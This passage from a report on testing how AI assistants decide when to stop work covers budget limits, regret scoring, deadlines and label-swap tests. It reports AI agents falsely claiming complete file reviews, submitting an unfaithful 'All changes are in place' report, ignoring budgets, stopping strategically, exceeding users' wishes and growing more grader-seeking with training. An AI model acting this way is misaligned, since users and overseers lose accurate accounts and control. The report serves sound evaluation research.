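Another model or a person can decide whether the evidence is good enough. In the warranty example, finding out for certain is still worth $50 to the user at 50% confidence, so a judge that earns no commission would reject the assistant's decision to stop unless the remaining work cost the user more than that.

However, the judge has access only to what the assistant collected, so it may not detect that the search avoided places where bad news was likely. If both models come from one provider, they may both favour its commercial interests and make the same mistakes. AI judges also tend to favour slower work, as in DSArena, so they need information about how much a delay would hurt the user. If developers train the assistant on the judge's verdicts, the judge becomes one more grader for the assistant to satisfy, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive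 Belief Updates* found that the tendency to satisfy graders grew with training.

### Reasons for every extension

Designers can require an assistant that asks for more time to state what it would check, how long that would take, and how likely the result is to change the user's choice. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" fails this test because it mentions a fact without stating it. An acceptable version would tell the user what the assistant already knows, so they can leave without missing it: "B's battery did badly in one test. I could look for a second test, which would take ten minutes."

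An assistant's reasons for continuing can be true and still mislead, because there is always another unread review it could propose reading. Its estimates may also be poor. The models that Lin and colleagues tested tended to underestimate how much work remained, so an estimate of ten minutes may well mean twenty. Users may also stop reading the reasons and approve requests by habit. Allowing only one request, unless the assistant has since found something new, would give users less to read and reduce nagging.

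The requirement also doesn't help when the provider gains from the assistant stopping, because the assistant can stop without asking. Under a flat subscription, the provider has this incentive on every task, so users need an honest reason for stopping more than they need one for continuing.

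## Testing whether an assistant respects the preference

A company choosing an assistant for its staff needs many test runs to judge these safeguards, rather than a few conversations, because the quality of one answer doesn't reliably show whether the assistant stopped in the right place. A fair test also needs tasks where the tester knows the correct answer, a written preference for each user, and a timed log of every step. From these runs, the tester can measure whether the assistant kept to the user's limits, how much the user lost because of where it stopped, and whether it reported what it left undone. Checking whether it favoured one conclusion takes a separate set of matched cases.

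### Keeping to the limits

The tester should make some limits too tight for the assistant to finish the task, because a limit it would never reach can't show whether it would stop. The tester should take measurements from the software's log, using rules fixed in advance. *R³-Bench*, for example, counts every accepted command against the budget, even one that fails. Once the budget is gone, its software blocks further commands and records the attempts, which shows whether the agent stopped by itself or tried to continue.

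*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to respect budgets, found that they still didn't always comply, and concluded that a strict budget needs a cutoff. A tester should therefore run the assistant without a cutoff to see how the model behaves on its own, then run it again with the cutoff to see the responses users would receive.

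An assistant that obeys a limit in one form may ignore it in another. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiating with each other coped well with a limit on turns. Under a time limit, they closed more deals when each turn included a vague reminder to hurry than when it included a countdown. Passing a test with a limit of ten searches is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will respect a limit of ten minutes.

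Hurrying can also make the answer worse. In a test case from *HoosierHelp* (2026), a user looking for housing help told the agent to hurry up. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, then made up a day, a time and a county for its search, although it could have left those fields empty, and recommended the wrong service.

### Regret under the user's own costs

An assistant can keep to every limit and still stop too early or too late. *Regret* measures how much worse a decision is, in expectation, than the best one available on the same evidence. When the decision is whether to stop, the calculation has to include the user's time.

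The laptop example shows why. The table compares three stopping rules for three users, who lose 20 cents, $1 or $3 for each minute they wait.

| Stopping rule | Right laptop | Regret at 20 cents | Regret at $1 | Regret at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend A at once | 70% | $48 | $23 | $0 |
| Continue to about 90% confidence | 90% | $12 | $0 | $10 |
| Continue to 99% confidence | 99% | $0 | $18 | $104 |

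Each rule works best for one user and poorly for another. A benchmark that scored only accuracy would rank the 99% rule first for all three users.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves a result that helps to locate the problem. It studies agents that collect tools from a ranked list and must decide when they have enough. The regret of a stopping rule is the sum of its mistakes, each weighted by its importance:

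regret = Σ |best value from stopping − best value from continuing|, summed over the steps where the agent chose wrongly

Counting mistakes without weighting them can rank assistants in the wrong order. An assistant that makes dozens of needless ten-second checks could have less total regret than one that stops once, just before a decisive result.

### Why quality and speed need one score

Evaluations often report the average quality of the answers and, separately, the share that arrived on time. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that multiplying these two numbers can badly misstate what the user gets.

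In their example, half of the answers arrive before a deadline. If an answer is late, a preset fallback action goes ahead instead. The on-time answers improve on the fallback by 0.05 on average, and the late ones would have improved on it by 0.35. The average answer is therefore worth 0.20, and multiplying by one half predicts a gain of 0.10. But the late answers deliver nothing, so the real gain is half of 0.05, or 0.025. In general:

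overprediction = π × t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on)

Here π is the share of answers that are valid, t is the share of valid answers that arrive on time, and v_late and v_on are the average gains of late and on-time answers. In the example, every answer is valid, so the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075. The error is zero if late and on-time answers have the same average gain, and becomes an underprediction if late answers have a lower one.

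The laptop assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose it follows the 90% rule, unaware that the shop closes in 15 minutes. It finishes in time only if the first check favours A, which happens 62% of the time, and then it recommends the laptop the user would have bought anyway. Recommending B takes at least 20 minutes. Before counting her time, a finished answer is worth $39 on average, and multiplying that by the 62% chance of finishing gives an expected gain of $24, but she gains nothing. If the assistant had told her the result of the first check, she would have gained $20 on average.

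### The laboratory experiment

Barazandeh and colleagues measured this error in a simulated automated laboratory that makes optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). A model received one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample and had to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample earned nothing and incurred a tiny penalty for removing it. Each sample came from one of 42 equally likely hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the exact value of each decision. If the model answered late, the laboratory rejected the sample.

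Most of the tests used Claude Haiku 5.5 and compared a fast mode that answers directly with a low-effort thinking mode. When time didn't count, thinking cut regret from 0.268 to 0.057, though much of the gain came from recognising that no time remained for further measurements. In a second study, where the model could only accept or reject, thinking scored 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly with a 60-second deadline, and 0.005 more with a 2.1-second deadline.

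The model had generated new answers for each deadline, so the researchers couldn't tell from these runs which answers the deadline had discarded. The central experiment therefore held the answers fixed. For each of 1,200 new cases, the model gave one fast answer and one thinking answer, with 60 seconds allowed. The researchers then applied the 2.1-second deadline to the recorded arrival times.

| At 2.1 seconds | Fast | Thinking |
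|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Gain predicted by multiplying | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Gain delivered | 0.048 | 0.023 |

The last two rows average over groups of similar cases. Without the grouping, the prediction for thinking mode would have been even further off, at 0.073. Of the thinking-mode answers that arrived on time, 96% contained no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking gained 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. Multiplying averages overstated thinking mode's advantage over fast mode by 0.024 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032).

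A repeat on 300 new cases found a similar error, 0.019, but this time thinking delivered slightly more value than fast mode, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the scoring error but weak evidence about which mode to use. Also, the slow answers may have been valuable because the cases were hard rather than because the model thought longer.

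The error depends on what happens when the assistant gives no answer. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the laboratory accepted a sample by default, the multiplication method understated the advantage of thinking at 4 and 6 seconds. A tester must therefore specify what the user would do if the assistant said nothing.

Deadlines also changed which model was best. On 480 decisions chosen to vary in difficulty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode delivered the most value by 2.1 seconds, and Opus 5.5 with paid faster output delivered the most from 4 seconds on. At standard speed, Opus's answers had an average value of 0.454, but only 0.047 of that arrived within 2.1 seconds. Even so, choosing a model by the flawed score changed the result in only 4 of 42 comparisons.

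A busy server can also delay answers that involve thinking. On one graphics processor running a small open model, raising simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the share of answers produced with thinking that met a 45-second deadline from 79.2% to 1.4%, while total output tripled. Testing an assistant on an idle server could therefore greatly overstate how often users will get its answers on time.

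These decisions were artificial, and an exact calculation would beat any of the models at them. But slow work can lose its value on more realistic tasks too. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test on company finance questions, a 60-second limit reversed the ranking of Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku, because Opus made longer series of tool calls. Training that ignores time can cause the same problem. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained an agent in a setting where thinking took no time, and the agent chose its slowest mode in over 93% of episodes. When thinking used up real time, it missed 79% of its deadlines.

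### Users with different costs of delay

To test whether an assistant adapts, the tester can give it the same task from several users and change only how much delay matters to them. One might say that her train leaves in ten minutes, and another that she has all weekend. The tester then scores every run once for each user, weighing delay as that user would. If the assistant has adapted well, the run made for each user should score higher for her than the runs made for the others.

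Rescoring old runs requires no new experiments, but it shows less than running them would. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) scored the same runs with different weights on success, cost and waiting time. This can show which fixed behaviour suits which user, but not whether an assistant changes its behaviour when it learns who is asking.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) comes closest to a benchmark for users who weigh the cost of tokens against a correct answer differently. Ning, Li and Kong save an agent's work partway through a question, then run it repeatedly from that point, either making it answer from what it has or letting it search up to three more times. A correct answer scores 1, minus λ for every thousand tokens, where λ is the cost of a thousand tokens divided by the value of a correct answer. They repeat the scoring at five values of λ. If tokens cost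 $1 per million and a user values a correct answer at 20 cents, λ is 0.005.

On 400 questions, allowing searches raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At a λ of 0.005, the extra tokens subtract 2.9 points from the score and the extra accuracy adds 4.2, so always searching beats never searching. At 0.01, the token penalty doubles and never searching is better. The benefit of searching varied widely between questions, so ideally the agent would search only where it helps, but predictions based on past runs explained less than 2% of that variation.

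SearchHorizonBench penalizes token use, so it still doesn't measure how much a person minds waiting. A tester could instead penalize each minute of waiting according to how much that user minds it. Tests should also vary the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models fell further behind the best policy given their own stated confidence.

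Tests of whether an assistant respects preferences about authority also need users with different preferences. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, with three users who differ in how much the agent may do without asking. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's wish 52.4% of the time.

### Honesty about unfinished work

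The tester checks honesty by comparing the assistant's final message with the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), with 12 models on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files when they falsely claimed to be complete, compared with 32% when they touched every file. They missed 77% when they admitted a gap, but the user then knew to keep looking. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so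 the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

An assistant could pass such a test by attaching a warning to everything. The tester should therefore include tasks the assistant can finish, and count needless warnings as errors.

A log of opened files also can't show whether the work does what the user asked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a dropdown menu to a web page and reported "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls still used text boxes. Finding this error required inspecting the page.

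### The label-swap test

A *label-swap test* checks for strategic stopping by comparing many matched runs. The tester sets up a choice between two laptops, A and B, that start out equally likely to be better, with the same loss if the user picks the wrong one. A prepared search tool returns early evidence that favours A in half of the cases and B in the other half, which are exact mirror images of the first. The tester then tells the assistant that the shop earns a commission on A, or on B, and records how long it investigates. A neutral assistant should take equally long whichever laptop earns the commission.

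The following average times are invented:

| Early evidence favours | Commission on A | Commission on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| B | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |

This assistant works 12 minutes longer when the leading laptop earns the shop no commission. If it were just favoring A's brand, it would take 12 minutes whenever A was ahead and 24 minutes whenever B was ahead, regardless of which brand paid the commission.

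Whether chance could explain the 12-minute difference depends on the number of runs. Suppose times within each cell have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 minutes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With six runs per cell, the standard error is about 6 minutes, and the result is borderline. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), which gave agents the same research task with different stated priorities, used six runs per condition.

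The tester should also compare the recommendations and the evidence behind them, because an assistant could spend equal time on both laptops and still accept weaker evidence for one. Some runs should let the assistant search freely, because prepared results can't reveal a bias in what it chooses to look up.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran a similar experiment. Four agents analysed synthetic health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol in some runs and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, keeping the numbers identical. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol the more likely cause. After running the correct analysis for the first time, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 further commands when the exposure was alcohol and 4.5 when it was the vaccine. The other agents also continued for longer with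 the vaccine, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Yang then used data in which the exposure was harmless, which matched the agents' beliefs about the vaccine but contradicted their beliefs about alcohol. Three of the four agents now worked slightly longer on alcohol than on the vaccine. The experiment supports the method, but it does not show that assistants stop early to earn money, because these agents had expectations and no commission.

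### When the stakes are unequal

The main objection to the test is that an honest assistant may have good reason to treat two conclusions differently, as when it checks whether two medicines are safe together. Its starting confidence in each conclusion can also matter. In the original laptop example, where A begins at 70%, an assistant following the best rule for a user who loses $1 a minute can choose A after one check but needs at least two to choose B. A tester who mirrored the evidence but not the starting confidence would wrongly conclude that this assistant was biased.

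The objection also applies to Yang's search times. Someone who thought a false alarm about a vaccine did more harm than one about alcohol would spend longer rechecking a result that showed harm from the vaccine. But that wouldn't justify using a worse analysis. When the exposure was harmful in the data, in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs Opus 4.8 based its answer on a flawed analysis that hid much of the harm.

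The cleanest solution is to give both options the same price, return policy and starting confidence, and change only the commission. The user's losses then stay the same, so they can't explain a change in stopping time.

If the stakes can't be made equal, the tester has to model them. For example, a user might be able to return B for a $30 fee, while a mistaken purchase of A costs her $200. If no more checks are possible, she should buy A only when she is more than 87% confident in it, since $200 × 13% is about $30 × 87%. An assistant that keeps checking when A is narrowly ahead therefore serves her well, and the tester should count only departures from the best rule for these losses as bias. The user or an independent party should set the loss figures beforehand, because a developer who chose them after seeing the results could excuse almost any bias.

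### What common measures miss

Preference votes can't reflect a delay that affects both answers, and Chen and colleagues showed that the votes also depend on how the text appears on the screen. Benchmark accuracy doesn't include time, so a slow run and a fast one can get the same score. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the same five tasks at every effort level, but took 3,024 seconds per task at high effort and 1,291 at low.

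Token counts measure effort, but they aren't comparable between models. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting dollars per verified success, the share of missed deadlines, and a curve of success against the deadline. More tokens or longer working times also don't necessarily mean more investigation. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that models write many of their reasoning tokens after the answer has settled. On the bug-finding tasks of *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 averaged 102 and 90 minutes, while Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra averaged about 13 minutes with similar or better results.

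Simulated users make large tests affordable, but the results depend on which model plays the user. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), users played by Claude accepted 23% to 49% of the assistants' offers of help, while users played by Qwen accepted 74% to 80%. The assistants ranked in the same order with both, so simulations seem more reliable for comparing assistants than for predicting how people will react to any one.

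AI judges may also miss what bothers people. Oh and colleagues' judges rated Claude Opus 5 highly for trustworthiness even though it often went further than the user wanted, or not far enough. But when 30 people read similar exchanges, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them, even though its work was correct. Because these people were reading about someone else's assistant, they didn't experience any delay themselves. To measure how delay affects users, the tester needs some who wait for the assistant themselves, with their own deadlines and the freedom to leave.
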